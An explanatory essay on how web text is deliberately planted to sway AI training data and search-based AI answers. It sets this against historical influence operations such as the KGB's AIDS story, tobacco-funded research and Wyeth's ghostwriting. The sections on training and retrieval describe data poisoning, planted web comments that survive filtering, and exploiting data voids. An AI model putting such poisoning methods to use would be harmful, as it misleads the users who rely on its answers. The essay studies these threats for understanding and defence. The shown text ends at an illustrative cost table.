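# Deliberate pollution of the information that AI systems learn from and retrieve

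## How text from the web reaches AI answers, and how it can be polluted on purpose

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the AI summaries above Google's search results, compose their answers from text that other people wrote. Much of that text comes from the open web, where anyone can publish. Information pollution means false, slanted or mass-produced text in public sources. It becomes a tool of influence when someone puts it there deliberately to change what AI systems tell their users. Governments, companies and political groups may all have reasons to try this, and the fear is that changing the answers will change what societies decide.

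A web page can affect an AI's answer by two routes. A developer may train a model on the page months before anyone asks the question. Or a search system may find the page when someone asks and pass its text to the model, which engineers call retrieval. If someone publishes a page in English falsely alleging that a small country's election commission destroyed ballots, what happens to that page depends a good deal on the route.

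### Training

A large language model is a program that estimates which word, or piece of a word (a token), is likely to come next in a text. In pretraining, the first and by far the most expensive stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts well across trillions of tokens. Training on the ballots page would change those numbers. The finished model does not store the page as a file that anyone could look up and delete, although models do sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word.

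Commercial developers seldom disclose their training data in full, so the clearest view of the process comes from an open model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of developing a model family at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. In the main training mix, 76.1% of the tokens came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that automated programs (crawlers) collect by following links. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04%.

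The team began with 252.6 billion crawled documents and reduced each one to plain text. It then used simple rules to remove pages on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in languages other than English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates cut the number to 9.7 billion, and later selection cut it to about 3.2 billion, roughly one in eighty of the documents crawled.

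The ballots page would probably pass the rules, unless its site was already on the blocklist. Copying it across two hundred websites would gain its publisher less than one might expect, because the team also merged near-identical documents and kept only the most recently crawled one. This included copies on different domains that differed only in their headers or footers. Two hundred rewritten versions would be harder to catch this way.

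The surviving documents then went through a quality classifier, a small program that scores text by how closely it resembles examples of good text. Those examples were mostly questions with explanatory answers and conversations with chatbots. Ettinger and colleagues dropped low-scoring text and repeated the best up to seven times. None of these steps checks whether a claim is true. The training data could therefore include several copies of a fluent but false explanation and omit a clumsy but accurate report of the same events.

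Other published pipelines are much the same. *FLUX* (2026), which presents a newer method of preparing Common Crawl text, calls the core design of existing pipelines largely homogeneous. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on English and Chinese pages crawled up to October 2025. Before training, the developers blocked known malicious domains, removed duplicates, and applied a classifier for sensitive content and model-based quality filters. Blocking known malicious domains helps only against sites that somebody has already identified. The largest companies may well do more, or use different methods.

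Inserting text into training data in order to change how the resulting model behaves is called data poisoning. Some attackers want a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger phrase occurs; others want to shift the model's ordinary answers. Either way the text has to get in first, and Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for one cheap method, which is to post comments under other people's web pages. They multiplied three probabilities:

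P(included) = P(page carries comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Graf and colleagues detected comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in stored copies of the pages, to avoid harming live sites, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived extraction. Olmo 3's filters let through 5.5% of these pages. Together, these rates imply that an attacker who picked pages at random would succeed on about 0.13% of them, or one in 750, while one who tried only pages with comments would succeed on about one in 25. Moderators and protections against automated posting would lower both figures, and the estimate rests on a single pipeline, as Graf and colleagues acknowledge.

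The planted text made little difference to whether pages passed the filters. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% survived, and Graf and colleagues do not regard the difference from pages with planted text as significant. These filters score whole documents and are designed to remove junk, so they are unlikely to catch a sentence of propaganda at the foot of a decent recipe page.

Post-training follows pretraining and turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Olmo 3 was trained on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks where it was rewarded for good results. The developer assembles this material much more carefully than a web crawl allows, and a stranger's web page has little chance of entering it directly. Post-training can also weaken what a model learned in pretraining. In the small models that Graf and colleagues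 trained, a planted preference for one brand over another faded after post-training, and it faded more in the larger of these models.

### Retrieval

A model that works only from its training has no information about last week's news, so most chatbots also search the web. As Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) describe in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, the system finds web documents that match the question, appends them to it, and instructs the model to answer from them. This leaves the model's internal numbers unchanged but adds text written by strangers to its prompt.

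To get that far, the ballots page must be in a search index, the catalogue of pages that a search engine has crawled. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, a page can appear as a supporting link in the company's AI answers if it is indexed and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a short extract, with no further technical requirements.

An eligible page still has to be selected, and selection depends on more than the user's own words. Google describes a step called query fan-out, in which the model generates several related searches from one question. A question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds may lead to separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free methods and prevention. This probably helps a polluter. The ballots page would be unlikely to rank for a broad question about whether the country is a democracy, because thousands of established pages address it.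 It might rank for a narrower search about ballot storage that the model generated from that question, and the user would never see that search.

OpenAI runs one crawler for training, GPTBot, and another for search, OAI-SearchBot. Site owners can allow or refuse each one in robots.txt, a file of instructions to crawlers. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. A polluter would allow both, and the same page could then affect answers through training and through search, at different times.

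### Data voids

A false page has more effect when there is little other text on its topic. Many sources agree on Plato's main ideas, so one false page about them has little effect. A data void is a topic with little reliable text, so anyone who publishes on it supplies most of what a search will find.

The BBC reporter Thomas Germain got Google and ChatGPT to repeat a false claim by publishing it on his own little-visited website, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. His article ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, cited an invented contest in South Dakota, and put him first. Within 24 hours, both Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to anyone who asked. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later tried to take the title with a rival article, but failed. Germain's main explanation is that by then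 other pages supported his claim, including some blog posts and his own BBC article, which repeated the ranking while explaining that it was false.

This is one reporter's stunt and gives no success rate, but the failed sequel suggests that the first text to fill a void can be hard to dislodge, and that even a debunking may reinforce it. Voids also occur in more serious settings, such as the first few hours of a news story. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker can more easily produce a large share of the online text in languages that have little of it. A newly invented allegation also comes with a void, because nobody has written a rebuttal yet, so the ballots page may be the only page about those ballots on the day it appears.

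### Speed, persistence and repair

Germain's page reached AI answers through retrieval in less than a day, but text takes months to reach them through training. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a specification page, says that the model's training data ends in June 2026 and gives its release date as 1 September. *Claude Fable 5*, the page for the preceding model, lists data up to January 2026 and a release on 9 June. Even text published just before the cutoff therefore waited between two and five months for the model's release, and text that just missed it had to wait for a later model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, so a page published that May could hardly influence the model's answers except through retrieval.

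Text takes a long time to reach a model through training, and it then stays for as long as the model is in use. Anthropic promises not to retire Claude Fable 5.1 before September 2027, so text that the model absorbed in the spring of 2026 could affect its answers for more than a year. Some models last much longer. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists Claude Opus 3, with data up to August 2023, alongside models released in 2026. Deleting the original page does not help much, because Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots and developers reuse them. Ettinger and colleagues used 104 of them. With retrieval, a page affects answers only while the search system keeps selecting it.

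When an answer comes from training alone, the reader also has no document to inspect and must trust the model or check elsewhere. Sadeddine and colleagues call this a "source barrier". Retrieval usually provides links, so a careful reader of the ballots story could notice that it relies on one unknown website. But Germain told Scientific American that links are sometimes missing, and that sometimes the linked page does not contain the information.

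If a search company discovers the ballots page, it can drop the site from its results, and its next answer won't draw on it. OpenAI's search takes about 24 hours to adjust when a site changes its own robots.txt, which suggests roughly how fast a removal could take effect. However, the publisher can open a new site the next day. Removing the influence of text from a trained model is much harder, and Graf and colleagues warn that it may require retraining from scratch. Training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Pretraining and the stages that directly follow it took 47 of those days. Olmo 3 is a modest model by commercial standards, so no company is likely to start again over one false story. Further post-training is faster and cheaper (it took nine days for Olmo 3) and can teach a model to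 answer differently on a given subject, but the developer first has to know which subject to correct.

### What counts as deliberate pollution

Pollution is deliberate when the publisher aims text at an AI system and intends to change answers. Planted text is text that someone publishes mainly so that an AI system will learn from it or retrieve it. Planted text can be true, such as an accurate but one-sided article published in a thousand versions.

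Many bad AI answers are not the result of deliberate pollution. When Google's AI summaries were new, one of them advised a user to mix glue into pizza cheese to stop it sliding off. The system had picked up worthless text that nobody had published to influence its answers. Some website owners also publish careless AI-written articles to earn advertising money, not to influence what chatbots say. These articles may well damage later models. Sadeddine and colleagues describe model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models repeat old errors and lose less prominent facts.

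A developer, or a government with power over one, can also slant a model directly by choosing its training data or standing instructions. Sadeddine and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese model that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and describes the reunification of Taiwan with China as unstoppable. Only people without such control need to plant text on the web to influence a model.

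Graf and colleagues distinguish outside attackers who use a model to reach its users from those who want to degrade the model itself, for instance by making it produce nonsense on certain topics. Only the first group needs the model to stay useful and trusted, and it is the group relevant to public decisions.

It can be hard to tell whether a text was meant to influence AI systems. Propagandists wrote for human readers long before chatbots existed, and crawlers collect that writing too. The best-known suspected case of text aimed at machines is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state content in many languages. That suspicion rests partly on inference about what the network's operators want. A model trained on a propaganda article learns from the same words whether or not the author was writing for AI systems, but intent matters for predicting how much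 such text will appear and for deciding whom to blame.

### The claim as a chain

The claim that interested parties will steer societies by polluting what AI systems read is really six claims, each of which depends on the one before:

1. Someone has a motive: a change in AI answers would be worth more to them than it costs.
2. They publish text for that purpose.
3. The text reaches the system, either by surviving crawling and filtering or by ranking well enough for retrieval.
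4. The answer changes, compared with what the system would have said without the text.
5. The reader believes the changed answer.
6. A decision changes, such as a vote, a purchase, a medical choice or a law.

People often treat evidence for one link as evidence for the whole chain. A count of the articles that an operation has published doesn't show whether any model took them in. Germain's hot-dog page changed the answer, but there is no sign that anyone believed it or acted on it. The fourth link is the easiest to misjudge, because it requires comparing the chatbot's answer with the one it would have given if nobody had planted anything for machines to read. A chatbot that repeats the false story about the ballots may have found it in an ordinary newspaper that reported it as true, in which case the planted text made no difference.

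## How influence operations targeted trusted sources before chatbots

Before chatbots, governments and companies that wanted to change opinion often tried to influence the sources that journalists, doctors and voters relied on. They planted stories in newspapers, paid for research, ghostwrote medical articles, edited Wikipedia and competed for the top of search results. The historical record is good evidence that they had a motive, published material and got it into these sources, but much weaker evidence that it changed anyone's decisions.

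### The story that the United States made the AIDS virus

In July 1983 the *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet daily in New Delhi, published a letter under the headline "AIDS May Invade India". The anonymous writer, supposedly a well-known American scientist, alleged that AIDS came from the Pentagon's biological weapons experiments, and named Fort Detrick, an army laboratory in Maryland. Kathleen Bailey, then a State Department official, explained in *Soviets Sponsor Spread of AIDS Disinformation* (1987) why such a story would begin in India. She wrote that Western journalists insisted on proper sources, so Soviet agencies often got a friendly foreign newspaper to publish a story first and then cited that newspaper.

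Little happened for two years. Then, in September 1985, the KGB, the Soviet security service, sent a telegram asking its Bulgarian counterpart to help persuade people abroad that secret American weapons experiments had caused AIDS. The historians Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring published the telegram in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*. In it the KGB cited "facts" from the Indian press, which meant the *Patriot* letter. Selvage and Nehring suspect that the KGB had planted that letter. If so, it was giving an ally its own fabrication as evidence.

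The following month a Soviet weekly, *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, repeated the charges and credited the "well-respected" *Patriot*. According to the State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987), the article did not mention that its source was a 27-month-old anonymous letter. When an American diplomat in New Delhi asked the *Patriot*'s editor about the letter, the editor could not recall publishing anything like it. The Soviet embassy in Bangladesh later supplied the publication date.

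Few newspapers repeated the story at this stage, because editors knew that Moscow controlled the Soviet press. It spread widely only after a scientist had argued for it and a Western newspaper had interviewed him. Jakob Segal, a retired biophysicist in East Berlin, argued in a 52-page paper that Fort Detrick had made HIV in 1977 by combining a sheep virus with a human one. Virologists in East and West rejected this. Nobody had cloned those two viruses until the 1980s, and stored blood samples showed that HIV had been in Africa since at least 1956. But the paper was full of technical language that lay readers could not assess. Copies circulated at a summit of non-aligned countries in Zimbabwe in 1986, and that October London's *Sunday Express*, a newspaper nobody suspected of Soviet sympathies, published an interview with Segal. A major wire service picked it up within hours. Within weeks,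 Bailey wrote, the accusations had appeared in major newspapers in more than 30 countries.

The State Department traced one path the story took from there. *The Times* of London refuted Segal's arguments within five days, but in mid-November a Spanish magazine printed excerpts from the interview anyway. In February 1987 the Argentine newspaper *Diario Popular* carried the story, which one of its journalists had lifted from the Spanish magazine. TASS, the Soviet news agency, then reported it from Buenos Aires, citing *Diario Popular*, and a Nigerian newspaper printed the TASS report on 7 February. *Diario Popular* published a retraction the same day. A Nigerian reader would have seen a report from Argentina and had no reason to connect it to Moscow or East Berlin.

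Thin news coverage helped Soviet influence operations. Many newspapers in Africa, Asia and Latin America could not afford Western news services, while the Soviet news agency TASS had bureaus in 66 developing countries and readily supplied these papers with news. Some papers also took Soviet money to print stories.

The effect of all this is harder to judge. In 1986 Bailey met an African official who blamed the United States for the virus, partly because he thought so many newspapers would not carry the story if it were false. He changed his mind after she explained where the story had come from. The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* describes immense numbers of people coming to believe the story, but cites no survey from the time. In the same interview, Selvage points to South Africa, where President Thabo Mbeki took up several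 AIDS conspiracy theories he had found on the internet, including the one about Fort Detrick. The resulting delay in providing effective drugs may have contributed to as many as 300,000 deaths. This is the most serious consequence anyone has linked to the story, but the link is loose, because Mbeki also listened to scientists who doubted that HIV causes AIDS, an idea that did not come from the KGB.

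Selvage notes that some gay Americans were already accusing their government of creating the virus in 1983, and that the KGB's main addition was the location. In *Disinformation squared* (2016), Geissler and Sprinkle found no evidence that the KGB directed Segal, and concluded that the Stasi, East Germany's security service, had claimed successes it did not achieve. Selvage and Nehring give the Stasi a larger role. About 90% of the Stasi's foreign intelligence files are gone. In *Were our critics right about the Stasi?* (2019), Geissler and Sprinkle replied that the Stasi's efforts were late, inept and inconsequential. If they are right, Segal believed what he wrote, and his was the most persuasive text in the campaign.

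### Tobacco companies and the scientific literature

By 1950 leading medical journals were publishing strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the tobacco industry could not make that evidence disappear with newspaper stories. In 1954 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies and John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hill persuaded the companies that funding science would serve them better than avoiding it. They could keep a controversy going by supporting researchers who doubted the link between smoking and disease. Nobody had to fake a result, because a company could get the literature it wanted by choosing which researchers to fund.

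Companies also hid their role in other people's publications. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship*, a study of Philip Morris's dealings with a research institute in Bangkok, reports that the company wanted regional teams of "independent" experts on secondhand smoke, overseen by a coordinating scientist and American lawyers. British American Tobacco ghostwrote reports on advertising bans that the International Advertising Association issued in 1983 and 1986 with J. J. Boddewyn. Boddewyn did not disclose his industry ties in them, according to *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*. A legislator who consulted the reports could not have known that a cigarette company had drafted them.

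Braun and colleagues counted 8,077 articles up to January 2022 with at least one author from the tobacco industry. The count is a poor measure of how much of the literature is misleading, because most of the articles are about subjects such as chemistry and toxicology, barely 1% fall under public health, and China's state tobacco company contributed to almost a third of them.

As late as 1999, tobacco companies maintained that the hazards of smoking were unproven, although some of their own scientists privately disagreed. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, an analysis of the companies' part in scientific events, attributes significant delays in dealing with the harm to the industry's disinformation. This is very plausible, but the industry was also lobbying, advertising and fighting lawsuits during those decades, and nobody has been able to separate the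 effect of the research from the rest.

### Medical articles that drug companies wrote

The best inside view of such an operation comes from litigation against the drug company Wyeth. More than 14,000 people sued over breast cancer they developed while taking its hormone therapy Prempro, and about 1,500 internal documents became public. Fugh-Berman (2010) used them in *The Haunting of Medical Journals* to reconstruct how Wyeth and its contractor DesignWrite put marketing messages into medical journals.

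DesignWrite wrote a first draft, Wyeth commented on it, and an academic physician then received the approved version and an invitation to be its author. DesignWrite made any changes the physician wanted and helped submit the article. It charged $25,000 for a report of a clinical trial and, at first, $20,000 for a review article. Between 1997 and 2003, this arrangement produced more than 50 peer-reviewed publications. The physicians apparently received no payment, and some did more than lend their names. One refused to sign until DesignWrite had made her numerous corrections.

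DesignWrite told its client, Wyeth, that journals mattered because research showed that doctors relied on them for credible information about products. Journals also offered legal protection, because American law forbids companies to promote a drug for unapproved uses but regulators do not treat a journal article as promotion. Wyeth's planners looked for questions that existing studies had not answered, and were instructed in one document to "fill the gap with review papers". The ghostwritten articles presented hormones as a possible protection against Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and wrinkles, although there was no good trial evidence for these benefits.

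One project, which included an expert meeting in 2001 and a journal supplement, cost Wyeth $413,140.60. The supplement went to 128,000 physicians and played down the risk of breast cancer from hormone therapy. In 2002 a large randomised trial, the Women's Health Initiative, showed that the therapy increased that risk and did not prevent heart disease.

Fugh-Berman, who had been a paid expert witness in the litigation, concludes that such articles almost certainly contributed to millions of women using hormones they had no medical need for. They probably did, but hormone therapy was already popular in the 1980s, before DesignWrite began this work, and Wyeth's sales representatives were visiting doctors throughout. The documents show what Wyeth bought and how widely it was distributed, but not how many prescriptions resulted.

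Wyeth was not the only drug company to do this. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes a $3 billion settlement between GlaxoSmithKline and the US government in 2012. The plea agreement covered ghostwritten articles that presented the antidepressant Paxil as safe and effective for adolescents, although the drug had failed on the main measures of the study the articles cited.

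### Covert editing of Wikipedia

Wikipedia was a trusted source that interested parties could edit without first persuading an editor or a professor. In 2005, staff of the American congressman Marty Meehan replaced the article about him with a biography from his office, which omitted his broken promise to serve only four terms. The same year, someone using a computer at Diebold, a maker of voting machines, deleted fifteen paragraphs from the company's article, including criticism of the machines' security. Other users soon restored the deleted text.

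The Diebold edit came to light in 2007, when the programmer Virgil Griffith released a tool called WikiScanner. At that time Wikipedia showed the public the network address of anyone who edited without an account, and Griffith matched millions of these addresses to the organisations that owned them. His tool also revealed edits from computers at the CIA and the FBI. A match identifies a network but not a person, so it cannot show whether a company ordered an edit or an employee acted alone. The method also misses anyone who logged in or edited from outside work.

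Professionals took more care in manipulating Wikipedia. In 2011, undercover reporters from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism posed as agents for the government of Uzbekistan and recorded executives of the British public relations firm Bell Pottinger boasting about their influence over Wikipedia articles. In 2013, volunteer editors blocked more than 250 accounts that they linked to Wiki-PR, an American company that sold Wikipedia editing to businesses. More recently, researchers have found Wikipedia articles that cite Pravda network sites.

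Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, so investigators can see exactly what an account changed and how long the change lasted, but they have no comparable record of how readers interpreted it.

### Search engines and data voids

Search engines gave influence operations another route, because a publisher could reach people as they were looking something up. In *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that she and Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft had noticed people building up web content around new terms that nobody else was writing about. Golebiewski called the phenomenon a data void. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) argued that a search engine with little good material to return for a query will return bad material. A page's position in the results matters a great deal, since fewer than 3% of searches on Microsoft's Bing led anyone past the first page.

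Their clearest example is Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas that few people searched for until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, activists on Twitter and Reddit were linking the town and the gunman to Antifa, a left-wing movement, because they knew that almost nothing else about either was online. The activists influenced the first page of search results and got "Antifa" into the autocomplete suggestions. Newsweek then ran an article about the rumour under a headline that attributed it to far-right media, but search pages cut off the attribution and showed only the accusation.

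A manipulator can also choose a data void and send people to it. Golebiewski and boyd describe activists who spread an unusual phrase in forums, on talk radio or in Wikipedia articles, knowing that people who search for it will find only the activists' side. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that his radicalisation began when he searched for "black on white crime" and found a white supremacist site. This is his own account, and it cannot show what he would have done without that search. But he named the query and the first website he reached, which is more detail than most of this record contains about any reader.

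Governments can fill a void just by publishing a lot. For *Winning the Web*, Brandt, Schafer and colleagues (2022) collected the top results for 12 search terms from Google, Bing and YouTube every day for 120 days. The terms concerned Xinjiang, the region where China has interned large numbers of Uyghurs, and the origins of Covid-19. In news searches for "Xinjiang", at least one Chinese state outlet appeared in the top ten results on 106 of the 120 days. Across all the terms, state media supplied about 22% of results in news search and 25% on YouTube, but only 6% in ordinary web search.

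The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *China Excels in Google Rankings on Xinjiang and Covid-19 Searches* quotes Schafer's explanation for the high rankings, that Chinese state media publish about Xinjiang every day and Western outlets do not. If so, the rankings could have arisen without manipulation. The overall percentages also depend on which search terms were chosen. Some, such as "Xinjiang Debunked", were phrases that Chinese state-linked accounts promoted, and ordinary users may seldom search for them.

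One of the twelve terms was "Fort Detrick". Chinese officials and state media had revived suspicion of the laboratory, this time as the source of Covid-19, and their videos filled about five of the top places on YouTube each day. Brandt and colleagues also found 19 outlets without official ties to Beijing, such as the *Helsinki Times*, that regularly republished Chinese state content word for word. Including them would have raised the state media total by nearly 10%. The study recorded what people could have seen but did not measure whether they clicked on it or believed it.

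### How far the record applies to AI

The KGB needed an Indian newspaper, and later benefited from a British one, because few people would have believed the story from Moscow. Wyeth needed professors for much the same reason. Finding a respectable name took time and money, and sometimes its owner objected. Someone who plants text for a chatbot may be able to skip this step. Germain's website had little or no reputation, but people who asked about hot dogs got his ranking from Google and ChatGPT, whose names they knew. In this respect, AI systems may be easier to exploit than newspapers or journals were, if readers trust chatbots' answers as doctors trusted journal articles.

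A summary can also hide where its information came from. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* examined literature reviews paid for by a foundation that Philip Morris International had financed. One review of e-cigarettes drew on studies that several tobacco companies had funded, and readers could discover this only by opening each study and finding its funding statement. A chatbot that condenses ten web pages into a paragraph can hide their origins in the same way, and it does so in seconds for every user who asks. Even when it links to the pages, users have to open them to see where the information came from.

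The African official whom Bailey met took the number of newspapers carrying a claim as a sign that it was true. Similarly, a retrieval system that finds the same claim on many pages may answer more confidently. In training, however, removing duplicates takes away much of the benefit of exact copies. Wyeth had earlier faced a similar problem when employees wanted to reuse commissioned papers. One employee told colleagues to give the new authors the ghostwriter's original draft and have them modify it. This would have produced different articles with the same message, which duplicate filters tend to miss.

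Data voids carry over most directly, because chatbots that search the web depend on search indexes and so have the same gaps. Planting text for models to train on has no close precedent. A KGB officer could open a newspaper and see whether the story had run, and Wyeth could count its publications, but someone who plants training text can't easily tell whether it changed a model's answers, even after the new model appears. The older operations also reached human readers directly, so they could work even if no other outlet repeated them, while a page that only crawlers visit has no effect unless it changes what an AI system says.

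False claims can also be easier to correct in chatbots than in newspapers, because a handful of companies control the most widely used chatbots and can change the answers each one gives all its users. Nobody could recall the AIDS story from hundreds of separate newsrooms. But a newspaper article is public, so *The Times* could read Segal's interview and answer it, while a false statement in a private conversation with a chatbot may never reach anyone able to correct it.

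These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often such operations succeed, because they became known only through a lawsuit, an opened archive or a careless edit. *Medical Ghost-Writing* notes that ghostwriting usually surfaces through a whistleblower, a court order or an academic who turns down an invitation. It reports estimates that between 11% and 50% of studies are ghostwritten, a very wide range for one of the best-documented practices of this kind. *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* lists further drugs whose documents were still under court seal. Operations that were never caught are missing from the record, which makes such operations look rarer than they were.

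Failed operations are also missing from the record, which makes the known ones look more effective than a typical operation. If the KGB had lost interest in 1984, the *Patriot* letter would now be a forgotten item in an Indian newspaper, and nobody would count it as a failed attempt. The people who describe the effects of these operations also often have reasons to exaggerate them. Stasi officers wanted credit, DesignWrite was selling its services, and the State Department was in a propaganda contest with Moscow.

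## Who gains from polluting what AI systems read, and at what cost

Planting text for AI systems takes money and effort, and exposure can bring embarrassment, sanctions or prosecution. People will keep doing it only if they expect changing an AI's answer to be worth the expense and risk, or if somebody else is paying. Those who expect a lot of pollution usually argue that many governments, companies and campaigns already meet one of these conditions.

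### Why AI answers attract them

A page of search results offers ten links, so a publisher in fourth place still gets some visitors. An AI assistant, as Sadeddine and colleagues describe, reads the pages for the user and writes one answer. A publisher whose claim gets into that answer has far less competition for the reader's attention. CampSight, a tool for candidates from the American progressive group Run for Something, is marketed on this advantage, with the claim that voters do all they can to block adverts but trust the answers to their own questions. The origin of a claim can also be lost as it is passed along, as happened when Nigerian readers got the AIDS story from Buenos Aires.

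Language models have made writing very cheap. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) used the reported wages and quotas of Russian propaganda workers to estimate that a short social media post cost about 44 cents to write by hand. A language model could produce one for less than three cents. Someone usually has to check the drafts, and that labour makes up most of the remaining cost. If a worker can check drafts four times as fast as they can write posts, the model saves money once more than about a quarter of its drafts are usable. A highly reliable model could cut the cost of content by up to 70%. These are 2023 prices, and Musser warns that writing is only part of an operation's cost. Text aimed at chatbots needs no fake followers, but it still has to survive filtering or rank in a search, which cheap writing doesn't guarantee.

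One page can in principle reach every chatbot whose crawler or search index picks it up, and a model can use an English page to answer a question in Polish. For retrieval, this saves less effort than it seems to, because different systems often use different pages. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews 45 studies of generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing or placing web content so that AI answers mention or favour it. One of those studies compared ordinary Google results, Google's AI summaries and the Gemini chatbot on 11,500 queries. Any two of the three had only 11% to 18% of their combined pages in common.

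Responsibility is also easy to deny. A government can publish through a website that looks independent, and a company can say that it wrote its articles for customers. Repeated wording used to expose coordinated campaigns. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can now turn one central instruction into thousands of different messages at almost no extra cost, while the people giving the instruction stay hidden.

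### The actors

Governments that want to influence other countries have large budgets and rather vague aims. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes a leak that included a 2023 planning document, which proposed deepening divisions among Western elites and encouraging protest. Such a government might want chatbots to give answers that make a foreign leader look corrupt or a war look lost. It can certainly afford to publish web pages. *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) estimates that one Russian contractor's Facebook adverts in the European Union cost at least $338,000 and brought about 123,000 clicks, or roughly $2.75 a click. Sanctions are one restraint. In May 2026 Britain sanctioned 49 people who worked for that contractor, including writers and translators. Kunst and colleagues argue that non-democratic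 actors face no accountability comparable to the rule of law that binds democratic states.

A government that controls its country's media wants citizens to get the official account wherever they ask. It already pays for the newspapers and broadcasters, so supplying AI systems costs it almost nothing extra. State-controlled text can also shape a model even if nobody planned it. In *No Water's Edge*, Wilde and Sherman (2023) see regime security as a concern linking Moscow's information policy at home and abroad. Leaked Russian budget files described by The Kyiv Independent name Vladimir Putin as the person who decides on funding for certain projects. Little restrains such a government at home. Its main difficulty is that citizens may use foreign chatbots, which draw on text it does not control.

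Political campaigns want chatbots to recommend their candidates before election day. Consultants charge from hundreds of dollars a month for simple monitoring to tens of thousands, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report from October 2026. One consultancy's proposal also listed a possible $200,000 success fee, according to EconoTimes' *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (2026). The audience is large enough to attract campaigns. In a September 2026 survey of 2,140 American adults, 21% said they had used AI, or planned to, for information on a candidate or ballot question, and 10% said the same about choosing whom to vote for.

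The return is less certain. EconoTimes also reports a study by the Center for Campaign Innovation of 3,816 chatbot answers about candidates for Congress. Answers that cited a candidate's own website were no more favourable than the others. Nobody changed any pages for the study, so it did not test planting, but the result might still make a candidate hesitate to pay $50,000 a month. Campaigns also have to put their names on their own pages, which opponents and reporters can read.

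Companies want AI systems to recommend their products. They can draw on advertising budgets, and because they track sales, they should be the quickest to stop planting content if it does not work. But the effect is hard to isolate, and Martinez concludes that agencies' claims about returns clearly go beyond what the research supports. After one website's owners optimised some of their pages, referrals from ChatGPT to those pages rose 5.7-fold, but referrals to the pages they had left alone also rose 3.5-fold because ChatGPT was growing. A client who saw only the first figure would have given the agency far too much credit. Advertising law and the fear of losing customers restrain companies with known brands much more than sellers who can quickly change their names.

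Ideological groups often have little money but many volunteers, most of whom believe what they write. They want AI answers to adopt their framing of an issue, or at least to treat it as respectable. The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) cites research by Dewey Square Group, a Washington public-affairs firm, which found that AI tools could read far-right sites and sites with very low factual standards more easily than centre-left or highly factual ones. The more open sites may not be trying to influence chatbots. Many publishers restrict AI crawlers because they want payment for their work, and a group that mainly wants to spread its views has no reason to do so. Either way, the crawlers collect more of the group's text and less of the newspapers'. The law does little to restrain these groups, since slanted opinion is legal in most democracies.

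A fraudster needs something much more specific, such as a false customer-service number for a bank. One victim may be worth thousands of dollars, so a page that reaches a handful of people can pay for itself. The fraudster risks prison but can operate from abroad under a false name, and the page only has to stay online for a few days.

People protecting a reputation usually want an AI's answer to leave something out. This is difficult because planting new text doesn't remove the old text, so they can only try to bury it. Wealthy clients can pay for this, as customers of Bell Pottinger and Wiki-PR did with Wikipedia. This group probably fears exposure more than any other on this list, because a news story about the cover-up would repeat what they were trying to hide.

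### When planting pays

For an actor who cares about results, planting text is worthwhile when

questions asked × chance the answer uses the text × chance the reader is moved × value of moving one reader > cost

"Uses" here means that the text changes the answer. For retrieval, Martinez models a related probability, that an answer cites a page, in three parts: the chance that the chatbot searches at all, that the search finds the page, and that the answer then cites it. In one study of Swiss queries, ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of runs, so no page could have affected even half of its answers through retrieval.

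Suppose someone wants to change AI systems' answers about whether a country should leave a military alliance, and someone else wants to change answers about a small town's vote on its water supplier. The numbers below are invented.

| | Military alliance | Town's water supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 5,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance the answer uses the text | 0.01% | 25% |
| Answers changed | 500 | 500 |
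| Chance the reader is moved | 1% | 5% |
| Readers moved | 5 | 25 |
| Value of moving one reader | $10 | $40 |
| Total value | $50 | $1,000 |
| Cost | $20,000 | $500 |

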